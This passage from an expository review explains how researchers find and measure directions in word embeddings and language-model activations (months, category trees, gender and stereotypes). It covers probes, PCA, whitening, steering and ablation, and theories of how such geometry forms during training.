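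The effect depends on the vectors being much shorter than the vocabulary. In the idealized theory, vectors long enough to reproduce the whole table would also reproduce the zeros, and the circle would disappear. Vectors of 1,000 numbers are too short to store such details, but they keep the broad seasonal pattern, which fills in the erased entries.

Karkada and colleagues put the months back in order using ten seasonal words, then varied the number of words. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so using four times as many words roughly halved it. Words chosen at random from the vocabulary did worse. The researchers had picked the seasonal words by how closely their vectors aligned with those of the months. The test therefore shows that Wikipedia contains enough words with the right signal, but not that a hand-picked list would work as well.

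A gender direction could persist in the same way. If thousands of words carry a slight gender association, removing the link between "she" and "nurse" might hardly change either word's position along that direction.

### Category trees split from coarse to fine

WordNet, a database of English words, arranges nouns in a tree by what they are a kind of, so "robin" sits under "bird" and "bird" under "animal". Nava and Wyart measured the distance between two nouns as the number of steps between them in the tree, and found that the average value of M* falls by about 70% with each step. They assume that this distance determines M*, and they use the fitted curve 1.967·e^(−1.235d), where *d* is the number of steps.

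Their main example has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal". Swapping the plant branch with the animal branch leaves every distance unchanged, and so does swapping "bird" with "fish". Because of these symmetries, the eigenvectors line up with the forks in the tree. For the fitted curve, the four largest eigenvalues are:

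| Eigenvalue | What the component separates |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | very little (all seven words have the same sign) |
| 2.7 | "plant", "flower" and "tree" from "animal", "bird" and "fish" |
| 1.8 | "flower" from "tree" |
| 1.8 | "bird" from "fish" |

The split between plants and animals is larger than the split between birds and fish because it involves six words rather than two. Nava and Wyart proved that broad splits always come before finer ones within a regular tree, provided that co-occurrence depends only on distance, stays positive and falls with each step. The table that determines the size of a small branch's split is a corner of the table for a bigger branch, and the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric table is at least as large as that of such a corner.

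The two finest splits have equal eigenvalues, so any combination of them is also an eigenvector. A measured component might separate "flower" and "bird" from "tree" and "fish", and a researcher who tried to interpret it would be looking for a concept that doesn't exist. Nava and Wyart therefore compared whole groups of components with the theory instead of matching them one by one.

The researchers sampled trees of 15 nouns from WordNet in which every word above the bottom level has exactly two branches. Only 21 words, such as "organism" and "cognition", could serve as the top of such a tree, and each contributed up to 5,000 trees. The leading components of the word vectors matched the theory much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words. With smaller trees of seven nouns, 144 words could serve as the top, and for most of them the match was better than with shuffled words.

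The unembeddings of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B, also matched the theory well. Nava and Wyart then tested middle-layer activations from Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using single words as prompts. These activations matched the theory better than chance, but much less closely than the unembeddings did. Nava and Wyart did not search for the best layer or prompt, so another choice might give a closer match. So far, the evidence for coarse-to-fine splits in language models comes mostly from unembeddings, the vectors that score output tokens.

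Park and colleagues found that the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from "animal" to "bird", is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the general concept. They explained this by its use to the model, which could then change the kind of animal while still representing an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors computed from their fitted curve, without a language model. The geometry may therefore be a by-product of word counts, so it is not by itself evidence that a model relies on it.

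### From calendars to social patterns

All of these proofs are about word embeddings, not transformers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* tested ways of predicting how a token's average activation changes from layer to layer, in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. A prediction based on co-occurrence did worse than one based on the model's average attention to each token. But average attention was strongly correlated with co-occurrence, which may explain why co-occurrence predicts as much of the geometry as it does.

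Words with several meanings are another difficulty. Nava and Wyart began with 17,566 nouns and kept 11,735 after removing those without a clear main meaning. A transformer can use context to choose between meanings. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the word "May" alone, its representation stayed out of place on the circle of months through all the layers. In a sentence about months, it moved into position over successive layers. The theory does not yet cover this process, which could matter for words such as "nurse", both a job and a verb.

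These tests mostly use patterns from grammar, calendars, maps, music and taxonomies, which have clear structures that researchers knew in advance. Social stereotypes have no agreed structure to compare with the components. Pairs like "king" and "queen" do involve gender, but it is part of what the words mean, whereas "nurse" is associated with women to a degree that reflects who has held the job.

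Stereotypes also conflict with the assumption behind the neat parallelograms that attributes vary independently across the vocabulary. Suppose gender and technology are equally strong attributes, but words associated with men are more likely to be technical, with a correlation of 0.5. By the formula of Korchinski and colleagues, the two components then each combine gender and technology. One runs from technical words associated with men to non-technical words associated with women, and accounts for 75% of the variance that the two attributes produce. The other runs from technical words associated with women to non-technical words associated with men, and accounts for 25%.

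## How are directions found, and how is their importance measured?

Because social patterns have no agreed shape to test for, studying them takes more general methods, and these can disagree about the same vectors. Four words with invented positions show how:

| | Topic | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| **mother** | 10 | 1 |
| **father** | 10 | −1 |
| **actress** | −10 | 1 |
| **actor** | −10 | −1 |

The variance is 100 along the topic axis and 1 along the gender axis, so the gender axis accounts for 1/101 of the total, or about 1%. Yet a linear probe that checks the sign of the second number gets every word's gender right. A probe's accuracy depends on how far apart the two groups are relative to the spread within each, and here neither group has any spread along the gender axis.

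Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the gender coordinate makes that axis larger but less informative. The variance along it rises from 1 to 10, and its share of the total variance rises from 1% to 9%, but the probe is now right only 63% of the time.

### Finding a direction

Principal component analysis needs no labels, but it finds the directions along which the data vary most. In the example, the first component is topic, and a plot of that component alone would put "mother" and "father" at the same point. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar effect in the four-layer network that learned an easy task and a hard one. When they kept only the two largest components of its internal vectors, the network still did the easy task perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. Its accuracy on the hard task rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. The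 more easy tasks they added to training, the lower the hard task ranked among the components.

The simplest way to find the direction of a chosen property is the difference of means, which is the average vector of the words that have the property minus the average vector of those that lack it. For the four words this is (0, 1) − (0, −1) = (0, 2), which lies entirely along the gender axis. If the groups also differ in something else, the direction will include that difference too. Suppose a larger set of words occupies the same four positions, but 60% of the female words are about family and only 40% of the male ones are. The difference of means becomes (4, 2), which is mostly topic. Even this mild imbalance has a large effect because the words are spread widely along the topic axis.

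Pairs such as "king" and "queen" reduce this problem, because the two words differ in little except gender. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, averaged the differences within such pairs for 27 concepts in Meta's LLaMA-2 7B. But Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) point out in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* that subtraction cancels any large component that both words share, so the resulting direction can seem to lie outside the large components merely because researchers computed it by subtraction.

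A linear probe learns a weight for each coordinate and turns the weighted sum into a probability, usually with the formula 1/(1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + b)). In the 60/40 set, a probe could classify every word correctly without using topic. When a property is harder to detect, a probe will use any feature that correlates with it. Park and colleagues give the example that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe could learn that correlation. Many probes also penalise large weights, which favours high-variance directions because they need only small weights.

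A probe's failure also doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a model trained on records of Othello games. Probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. Either distinction can be worked out from the other if you know whose turn it is, but only the second had a simple linear representation in the model.

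A probe's weights also differ in kind from a direction for steering the model. If the gender coordinate of every vector doubled, the difference of means would double to (0, 4), while the probe would need only half the weight on that coordinate to give the same answer. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) criticize researchers for routinely treating the two as interchangeable because computers store both as lists of numbers of the same length.

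Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn thousands of directions and approximate each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers interpret each direction by looking at which texts make it active. Training minimizes the squared error of the approximation, which, as Lampinen and colleagues warn, favours features with high variance. An autoencoder that left out gender in the four-word example would lose only 1% of the variance. The learned directions also may not match the concepts researchers have in mind. Acharya and colleagues found that, in Gemma 2 2B, the same direction was the best match for 5 of their 27 concepts.

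### Measuring size

A property's share of the variance is slightly different from a direction's. Lampinen and colleagues measure it as the fraction of the total variance that a regression on the property can predict. For a yes-or-no property, this fraction is

R² = p(1 − p)|**v**|² / total variance,

where **v** is the difference of means and *p* is the fraction of examples that have the property.

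For the four words, R² is ½ × ½ × 4/101, or 1%. In the 60/40 set it rises to 5%, because a word's gender also helps predict its topic. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this double counting by making their properties statistically independent. Social patterns in real text are rarely independent, so their shares can overlap.

The factor p(1 − p) also matters. With the same difference of means, a property present in half of the examples accounts for 2.8 times as much variance as one present in a tenth. Lampinen and colleagues compared properties with these frequencies in both their training and test data. Part of the advantage they found for common properties may therefore come from this factor alone.

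Two other measures describe all the eigenvalues together. If pₖ is the variance share of component *k*, the effective rank, or RankMe, is

RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

It equals *n* when *n* components have equal shares and the others have none, so it is a rough count of the directions that the vectors use. *RankMe* (2022) showed that it can predict how well models that learned without labels will do on other tasks. The second measure, αReQ, is the rate at which the eigenvalues fall. In language models they roughly follow a power law, in which the *k*-th eigenvalue is proportional to k^−α, and αReQ is the exponent α. For vectors of 2,304 numbers that follow the law exactly, the two measures are related as follows:

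| αReQ | Variance share of the first component | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 2,304 |
| 1 | 12% | about 300 |
| 2 | 61% | about 5 |

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues computed RankMe and αReQ from the final activations for 15,000 passages of text, and used them to divide training into phases. Both measures depend only on the eigenvalues, so they don't reflect what the directions represent. They would not change if gender moved from the fiftieth component to the first while the eigenvalues stayed the same.

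To find out where a particular concept lies, Acharya and colleagues compare its direction **v** with each ranked component **u**ₖ. The fraction of the direction's squared length that lies along the component is

Eₖ = (**v**·**u**ₖ)² / |**v**|².

They add up these fractions from the largest component down and plot the total against the cumulative share of variance. Random directions also produce a curve below the diagonal, so such a curve does not by itself show that the concept lies mainly along small components. Suppose three components hold 70%, 20% and 10% of the variance. A random direction has, on average, a third of its squared length along each, so after the first component its curve is at 33%, while the cumulative variance is at 70%.

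A concept's curve must therefore be compared with those of random directions. Acharya and colleagues score each curve by the signed area between it and the diagonal. Their concepts averaged −0.28 across 17 models, but random directions also scored between −0.16 and −0.21 in the nine Qwen models among them. The study ranks components using the unembeddings, so a low-ranked component might still hold much of the variance in the activations.

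### Changing the units

All these measures of size depend on the units of the coordinates, which training does not fully determine. Park and colleagues show this for the last layer, where a model scores each token by the dot product of the last activation and the token's unembedding. If the four vectors in the example were last activations, someone could divide the topic coordinate of every activation by 10 and multiply the same coordinate of every unembedding by 10 without changing the model's predictions. Gender's share of the variance would then rise from 1% to 50%.

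Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a trained model's vectors is a fact about that model, but argue that anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion must show that the geometry is stable across training runs. They also work out that the number of dimensions the vectors span stays the same under any reversible stretching, while effective rank, cosine similarity and variance shares stay the same only under rotation and uniform scaling.

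Park and colleagues propose a principle for choosing the units: concepts that can vary freely, such as gender and language, should be perpendicular. They assume that if you pick a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French or English tells you little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive what they call a causal inner product, which replaces the ordinary dot product of two directions **u** and **v** with

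⟨**u**, **v**⟩ = **u**ᵀC⁻¹**v**,

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. Using it is equivalent to whitening the vectors, which means dividing the coordinate along each principal component by its standard deviation. Whitening would turn the stretched cloud of (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) into a square.

Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so the whitened unembeddings have no dominant directions. The causal inner product may help compare concepts, but it cannot measure how large they are. Its central assumption may also fail for stereotypes. If the female words in a vocabulary are more often about family than the male ones, a word's gender gives some information about its topic.

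In LLaMA-2 7B, most of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under this inner product, but related concepts, such as pairs of languages, were less so. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that right angles appear "practically everywhere". In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 0.016. Lee and colleagues add that whitening can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts cannot vary freely, and that the theory covers only the last layer.

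A control by Acharya and colleagues also counts against a special role for the whitened directions. They used whitening to transfer concept directions from one language to another, then repeated this with a fake covariance matrix that had the real eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real matrix beat a method without whitening in 50.3% of comparisons, and the fake matrix beat it in 51.0%. At least for this task, neither dampening large directions nor the choice of which directions to dampen seems to matter much.

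### Comparing whole geometries

Researchers can also compare a model's geometry with human judgments without matching individual directions. In the Mantel test, they make two tables of similarities between the same items, one from the model and one from people, and calculate the correlation between corresponding entries.

Geng and colleagues applied this method to their 385 pairs of opposite traits. In the human table, two traits are similar if people give high ratings on both to the same fictional characters. In the model's table, they are similar if their vectors correlate. Each table has 73,920 distinct entries, and the correlation between the two tables was 0.765.

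An ordinary significance test would be wrong here because each trait appears in 384 entries, so the entries are not independent. Geng and colleagues instead repeatedly shuffled the order of the traits in one table, moving rows and columns together, and recalculated the correlation each time. The shuffled correlations centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0037. To check that near-synonyms were not producing the result, they also removed every comparison within clusters of traits that people treat as almost the same. The correlation across the remaining 79% of entries was 0.708. The human table was very reliable, with a correlation of 0.998 between tables from random halves of the raters.

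Directions with high variance can also dominate a Mantel correlation. Two components accounted for 59% of the variance among Geng and colleagues' trait vectors, so the test may largely measure agreement on those two. Lampinen and colleagues found that comparisons of this kind can badly mislead researchers about what networks compute. Two networks that both computed hard functions could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones.

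### Steering and ablation

Steering tests whether a model uses a direction, which the methods above do not show. Researchers either add a multiple of the direction **v** to the activation **h**, giving **h** + α**v**, or remove the part of **h** that lies along **v**. Removal, called ablation, replaces **h** with **h** − (**h**·**v̂**)**v̂**, where **v̂** is **v** scaled to length 1.

Park and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 the phrase "Long live the", which it was most likely to continue with "king". As they added more of the male-to-female direction, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. Across several such prompts, adding this direction barely changed the relative probability of "king" and "King", which suggests that it affected gender but not capitalization.

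The size of a push is hard to interpret. In the four-word example, moving "father" to "mother" takes a push of 2, while moving "father" to "actor" takes a push of 20. Similarly, in Lampinen and colleagues' network, flipping the hard answer took a smaller push than flipping the easy one. Measuring importance by the effect per unit of push would therefore favour small directions, whereas PCA favours large ones. Methods also scale their vectors differently, so the same value of α can mean different things in two studies. Yao and colleagues describe one solution, which is to measure pushes in standard deviations of the activations along the direction.

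Ablation has the opposite weakness, because removing a poorly estimated direction can destroy much unrelated information. Deleting the true gender axis from the 60/40 set would remove only 1% of the variance, and a word's gender could then be guessed only from its topic, with 60% accuracy. Deleting the direction (4, 2) would remove 81% of the variance, most of it about topic, but "mother" and "father" would still have different vectors.

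Acharya and colleagues measured the collateral damage from steering by how much worse the steered models predicted ten Wikipedia passages. They split each concept direction into parts and steered with each part separately. In Gemma 2 2B, the part along the largest tenth of the components did two to three times as much damage as the part along the smallest tenth. But two of the five models they tested did not show this pattern.

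### Controls

The first control is centring, or subtracting the mean. The vectors for "mother" and "father" in the example, (10, 1) and (10, −1), have a cosine similarity of 0.98. After subtracting the mean of the two, they point in opposite directions. The mean of all four words is zero, so subtracting it would change nothing. A study therefore has to state which mean it used. Acharya and colleagues trained probes on uncentred activations from Gemma 2 9B, and the probes did no better than chance on 25 of 27 concepts, probably because of how they interacted with the model's scaling.

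For steering, the basic control is a random direction of equal length, because a large enough change in any direction will disrupt a model. But a random direction lies mostly along components with little variance, so it is a weak control for a dominant direction. A stricter control also matches how much the activations vary along the direction.

When word vectors have 2,304 numbers, a linear probe can almost always split up to 2,305 words into any two groups, even groups chosen by coin toss. High accuracy on the training words is therefore not evidence that the vectors encode the property being probed. Better evidence is a probe that does better on new words than one trained on shuffled labels.

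Testing on held-out words matters for differences of means too. Park and colleagues left out one word pair at a time, computed the concept direction from the rest, and checked whether the left-out pair pointed the same way. For every concept but one of the 27, the relation between a thing and its parts, the left-out pairs lined up with the direction much better than 100,000 random pairs did. Even with held-out words, the result can depend on which words are tested. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a word-embedding model, scored 75% on one set of analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

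Finally, the groups should contain words of similar frequency. If the male words on a list are more common than the female ones, a supposed gender direction will partly measure frequency, a problem that affects some well-known measures of gender bias. Park and colleagues found a direction for the contrast between common words and rarer synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible", which was one of their 27 concepts. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that the embeddings of rare tokens also move more during training.

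### From "large" to "important"

Two properties that a network computes equally well can take up very unequal shares of the variance, as in the four-layer network. There, the easy task's share kept growing long after the network had learned that task, especially while it was learning the hard one.

According to Lampinen and colleagues, the gap arises because networks learn easy properties first and because there are more ways to compute hard ones. For example, a network can use several methods to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and these produce different patterns in its internal vectors. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained networks on the hard task first and counted every input pattern relevant to it.

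The biases varied between networks, so the size of a direction also depends on the architecture and on the form of the answers. In transformers that answered questions about simple English sentences, the identity of a noun took up more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural, probably because identity had more possible answers. Among image networks, one common design was biased towards colour and another towards shape, although both learned colour faster.

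A gender direction could therefore be large just because a model can easily learn gender from a single pronoun or name. A small direction for another stereotype would not show that the stereotype is harmless. Lampinen and colleagues give an extreme example from cryptography, where a system can perform every step of a computation correctly on encrypted data even though no simple method could read the information from the intermediate results.

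There are several good arguments for variance-based analysis. The large, easy features in these experiments did control the network's answers, so PCA found features that mattered, even though it missed others. Large features can also shape later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a network's internal vectors, using labels that an easy and a hard feature predicted equally well. When both features were strong predictors, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. Similarly, further training might be more likely to spread a bias to new tasks if the bias lies along a large direction.

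In language models, Bernas and colleagues extracted a few directions from activations during training and found that the gradients, which determine how training changes the model, were stronger along them than along control sets of the same size. This suggests that activation geometry reflects where learning is happening, but not that the finished model depends on those directions for any particular behaviour.

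Weighting every direction equally would not solve the problem, because many directions are mostly noise. Lampinen and colleagues note that in the simple network with two yes-or-no outputs, all but two dimensions of the layer before the output must be irrelevant to the network's behaviour. Steering is a better test, but researchers usually steer along directions found with PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test the ones those methods miss. Steering strongly along one direction can also mask other features that normally contribute to the same behaviour, making that direction look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the behaviour as completely as possible, then looking for everything inside the network that contributes to it.

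## Do transformers learn the same directions from text?

Co-occurrence counts determine word2vec's directions, but a transformer learns from much more than these counts. Still, the circle of months that Karkada and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B and the category trees in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* match what the counts predict. Matches in trained models don't show how the models learned these structures or how much else they learned.

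### A table of contexts and words

For next-token prediction, the natural table has a row for each word and a column for each context, meaning the whole string of words that comes before. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, argue that a model trained for long enough implicitly factorizes such a table, much as word2vec factorizes a table of PMI values. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text, and 0 if it never does. Subtracting each column's mean gives the centred table

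S̃(w, c) = S(w, c) − n(c)/V,

where n(c) is the number of different words that follow context *c*, and V is the size of the vocabulary.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis illustrate this with sentences about plants and animals. In the smaller, invented version below, every context has the form "The organism that … is the":

| | breathes air or water | grows roots | barks | has fins | has petals | drops acorns |
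|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **trout** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **tulip** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **oak** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Centring changes the entries in the first two columns to ½ and −½, and those in the other columns to ¾ and −¼. Singular value decomposition, the method behind latent semantic analysis, then splits the table into three patterns. The largest has a singular value of √3, or about 1.73, and separates "dog" and "trout" from "tulip" and "oak". The other two each have a singular value of 1. One separates "dog" from "trout", and the other separates "tulip" from "oak". As with the eigenvalues of M*, each singular value equals the spread of the word vectors along its direction, so the split between animals and plants accounts for 1.73/3.73, or 46%, of the variance among the four words.

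A pattern's size depends on how many different contexts share it. If twelve contexts fitted both animals and another twelve fitted both plants, the largest singular value would rise from 1.73 to 5. Repeating one of the sentences a million times would change nothing, because its entry is already 1.

Taken literally, the theory implies that a stereotype made up only of unequal frequencies would have no large direction in a fully trained model. Suppose that "The nurse said that" continues with "she" 90 times and with "he" 10 times. Both entries in the table are 1, so the table does not record the imbalance. The model still learns it, by scoring "she" higher than "he" by log 9, or about 2.2. That gap stops growing once it is right, but the scores of words that never follow the context keep falling, because only an infinitely low score gives a probability of zero. In the limit, the differences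 that keep growing determine the directions. Real models stop training long before this limit, so frequencies probably matter more in practice.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis also showed that, as in word2vec, the largest patterns come first in training. With a squared-error loss and small starting vectors, a pattern with singular value σ appears suddenly, after a time proportional to 1/σ. In the example, the model would learn to distinguish animals from plants in 58% of the time it needs to distinguish a dog from a trout. They have no proof for the loss that language models use, but a two-layer transformer trained with that loss behaved as expected. It could distinguish animals from plants after 20 passes through its small training text, and learned finer properties, such as living in water, between passes 40 and 200.

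The theory makes two unrealistic assumptions. It assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, but Gemma 2 2B has over a hundred times as many tokens as vector dimensions. It also assumes that training can place each context's vector anywhere, which ignores the transformer's architecture. In addition, the theory uses the centred table in place of the exact limit, and the proof that the two agree covers only symmetric cases.

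Zhao and Thrampoulidis built tables of 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from ordinary text, using children's stories and Wikipedia. Here too, few single components had an obvious meaning, but words with the same signs on all of the first five to seven components often formed a recognizable group, such as past-tense verbs, names or months.

### Why a concept becomes a direction

An earlier theory addressed the more basic question of why a concept such as gender should correspond to a single direction at all. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, treated every next word as a list of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal, but not whether it is "king" or "queen".

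A language model computes probabilities from dot products, so if **f** is the context's vector and **g** is a word's unembedding,

log [p(queen) / p(king)] = **f** · (**g**(queen) − **g**(king)).

Suppose the odds of a female word against a male one are the same in every context that leaves gender open. Then the difference between "queen" and "king" has the same dot product with each of those context vectors as the difference between "woman" and "man". The two differences therefore have the same projection onto the space these context vectors span.

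In real text, the odds vary with the context, partly because of stereotypes. Jiang and colleagues therefore give a second explanation, based on contexts that determine the concept. After "The king's wife is the", the probability of a male word should be close to zero, so training keeps pushing the unembeddings of "king" and "queen" further apart, and likewise those of "man" and "woman". Gradient descent, the standard training method, is known to converge to one particular direction in problems of this kind, so the difference vectors of all the pairs end up pointing the same way. Jiang and colleagues proved this for a simplified part of the training problem.

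They then simulated training with three to seven concepts, choosing the links between the concepts and their probabilities at random. The difference vectors for the same concept had average cosine similarities above 0.97. They also compared LLaMA-2 7B's activations on French and Spanish versions of the same passages. The average difference pointed more towards the unembeddings' French–Spanish direction than towards those of unrelated concepts, but the similarity was far lower than in the simulations.

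The simulated concepts became directions even when their probabilities were random, so a clean direction for gender isn't evidence that gender is an especially frequent pattern in the text. The theory explains why the direction exists, but doesn't predict how much of the variance it accounts for.

### Contexts that never repeat

Removing the first two columns from the table of organisms leaves four contexts, each with a single possible next word. All three singular values are then 1, and "dog" is as far from "trout" as it is from "oak". Most contexts in a language model's training text also appear with only one next word, because a passage of several hundred words almost never occurs twice. The theory of neural collapse, which describes networks trained until they make almost no errors, predicts that in such cases the vectors for different answers end up equally far apart, whatever the contexts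 mean.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested this on three artificial languages in which contexts with different answers had no next words in common. Each of the 800 examples in the simplest language consisted of an arbitrary ID number, a shade such as "dark red" and a figure such as "small circle". The model had to answer with one of eight labels, such as "red circle". These labels were unrelated symbols to the model, so the answers gave no indication that red circles and red squares have anything in common.

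The models still learned the connection. After 30 passes through the data, contexts that shared a colour or shape had similar vectors, and in some models the similarities correlated almost perfectly with the number of shared attributes. With further training, this structure faded and the vectors moved towards being equally far apart. In larger models, the early structure was stronger and the later distances were closer to equal. The same happened in a language with subjects, verbs and objects, and in one where the answer depended on a sentence's grammatical tree, although small models kept more of the structure in the tree-based language.

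The effect also appears in a model with no attention, which adds up the vectors of a context's words and scales the sum to length 1. The first training step in this model depends on how often each input word occurs with each answer. "Dark red" and "light red" occur with the same four answers, so training moves their vectors the same way. Because individual words recur across contexts, their co-occurrence with answers can shape the vectors even though every context is unique.

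When the researchers left out the scaling, the meaningful structure lasted to the end of training. It might also last in real language models, for a different reason. In the artificial models, the structure faded over thousands of passes through the same examples, while large language models see most of their training text only about once. Zhao and colleagues leave open how their results carry over to that case.

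### The first steps of training

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for a transformer's weights shortly after training begins. The formulas combine three kinds of statistics. The first is how often one word directly follows another, which in children's stories links "red" to "ball" and "truck". The second is how similar two words are in the words that come before them, which links "happy" to "sad" and "excited". The third is how often one word appears anywhere before another in a passage, which links "fish" to "pond" and "lake".

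Early in training, the table that turns vectors into predictions is proportional to

B(i, j) = P(i)·P(j | i) − P(i)/V,

where P(i) is the frequency of word *i*, and P(j | i) is the probability that word *j* comes next. If a word becomes twice as common and keeps the same neighbours, its row in this table doubles. Word frequency, which M* largely removes, therefore has a strong influence on a young transformer, and a text that mentions "he" far more often than "she" could affect its directions.

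Im and colleagues tested the formulas on a three-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. With a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 throughout training. With a learning rate ten times as high, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100. They also tested the formulas on Pythia-1.4B, a language model whose developers published copies saved during training. The similarities between its tokens matched the formulas closely at first, then diverged, starting in the lower layers.

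Similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour, so in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella tested directly how much of a model's performance early in training depends on average statistics. They studied the attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each token, a head assigns attention weights to that token and the ones before it, then takes the weighted sum of vectors computed from them. The mean field is what a head does on average. For example, it includes the average weight the head gives to "October" when processing "was", measured across a large body of text.

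The researchers replaced the heads' real weights with these averages, rescaled to add up to 1 in each passage. They also replaced the vectors that the heads pass on with averages for each token. The order of the earlier words then makes no difference to a head's output. They did this for the 1,000 most common tokens, which make up 65% of the text, and left the attention of other tokens unchanged. They repeated the test on 19 saved copies of each of three Pythia models, which have 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters.

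Up to about step 100 of training, the replacement raised the loss by at most a few thousandths of a nat, a unit of prediction error. The models were learning a lot at this stage. Their loss fell by more than three nats, which corresponds to making the correct token about 20 times as probable. But the heads' weights had barely changed from their random starting values, so each head did little more than average the tokens so far, giving each token attention roughly in proportion to how often it appeared. The learning took place in the embeddings and in the parts of each layer other than attention.

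From step 128, the loss with average attention started to exceed the loss with real attention. All three models reached this point after the same amount of text, although the largest has 75 times as many parameters as the smallest. Pythia models train for 143,000 steps, so average attention is good enough for less than 0.1% of training. The gap between the two losses widened sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when Pythia models develop induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. By the end of training, the larger models made better predictions than the smaller ones with real attention but similar ones with average attention, so their advantage must come mostly from adapting their attention to the particular passage.

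### Collapse, expansion and compression

The early phase would matter more for a finished model if the directions that form first also stayed the largest. Li and colleagues measured how the spread of the final activations changed as Pythia and OLMo-2 models trained. They used RankMe, a rough count of the directions in use, and αReQ, which measures how steeply the variance falls from one component to the next. The spread went through three phases while the loss fell steadily.

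During the first, short phase, while the learning rate was still rising, the activations collapsed onto a few directions. In the second phase, the activations spread out, and the effective number of directions grew two to three times. In the third, variance became concentrated in the directions where it was already largest and shrank in the others. The same phases appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in intermediate layers. However, OLMo-2 7B showed signs of a further expansion and compression late in training.

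To link the phases to what the models were learning, the researchers compared each Pythia model's probabilities with those from a lookup that finds the longest phrase before the current token that also occurs in the training text and counts what followed it there. Agreement rose during the expansion and peaked near its end, so the models seem to learn the statistics of short phrases in this phase. During the compression, agreement levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose steeply. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases.

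Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small model in which the features are a linear function of the input. This required some answers to be more common than others, and fewer dimensions than answers. The model first separates the common answers along a few directions, and its vectors then spread out as it becomes more confident about those answers. By the time it starts to separate the rare answers, no unused dimensions are left, so it reuses existing directions, and the largest grow fastest. When either condition was missing, the vectors only spread out, and the spread eventually levelled off.

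In the small model, common patterns create the first large directions, and these remain the largest. But the largest direction also comes to carry information about rare answers, so it no longer corresponds only to a frequent pattern. RankMe and αReQ don't identify individual directions, so it is unknown whether this happens in language models. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

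In one of their tests, keeping only the top ten directions of Pythia-1B's activations lowered its accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, from 83.8% to 22.5%. The same change lowered OLMo-2 7B's accuracy from 97.0% to 15.5%, while guessing would give 25%. Removing the top directions instead made little difference. At least for answering science questions, these models depend on information spread over many smaller directions rather than on the largest few.

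Further training after pretraining changes the geometry again. In Tülu 3.1, a chat model based on Llama 3.1 8B, RankMe rose while the model was trained on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, then fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. A chat model's largest directions may differ from those it had after pretraining.

### Average attention in finished models

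Attention becomes specific to the passage early in training, but word counts might still predict a token's average activation. Adler and colleagues tested this on fully trained models. For each of the 1,000 most common tokens, they measured the average activation at every layer, then tried to predict it from the token's embedding and the model's own weights. In the main version, they used average attention to set how much each token takes in from the others. In another, they instead used co-occurrence counts within five words on either side, converted to proportions. In a third, they left out the other tokens.

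They scored each prediction by its cosine similarity to the true average activation, after subtracting the mean over all tokens:

| | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 (numerically unstable) |
| No other words | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |

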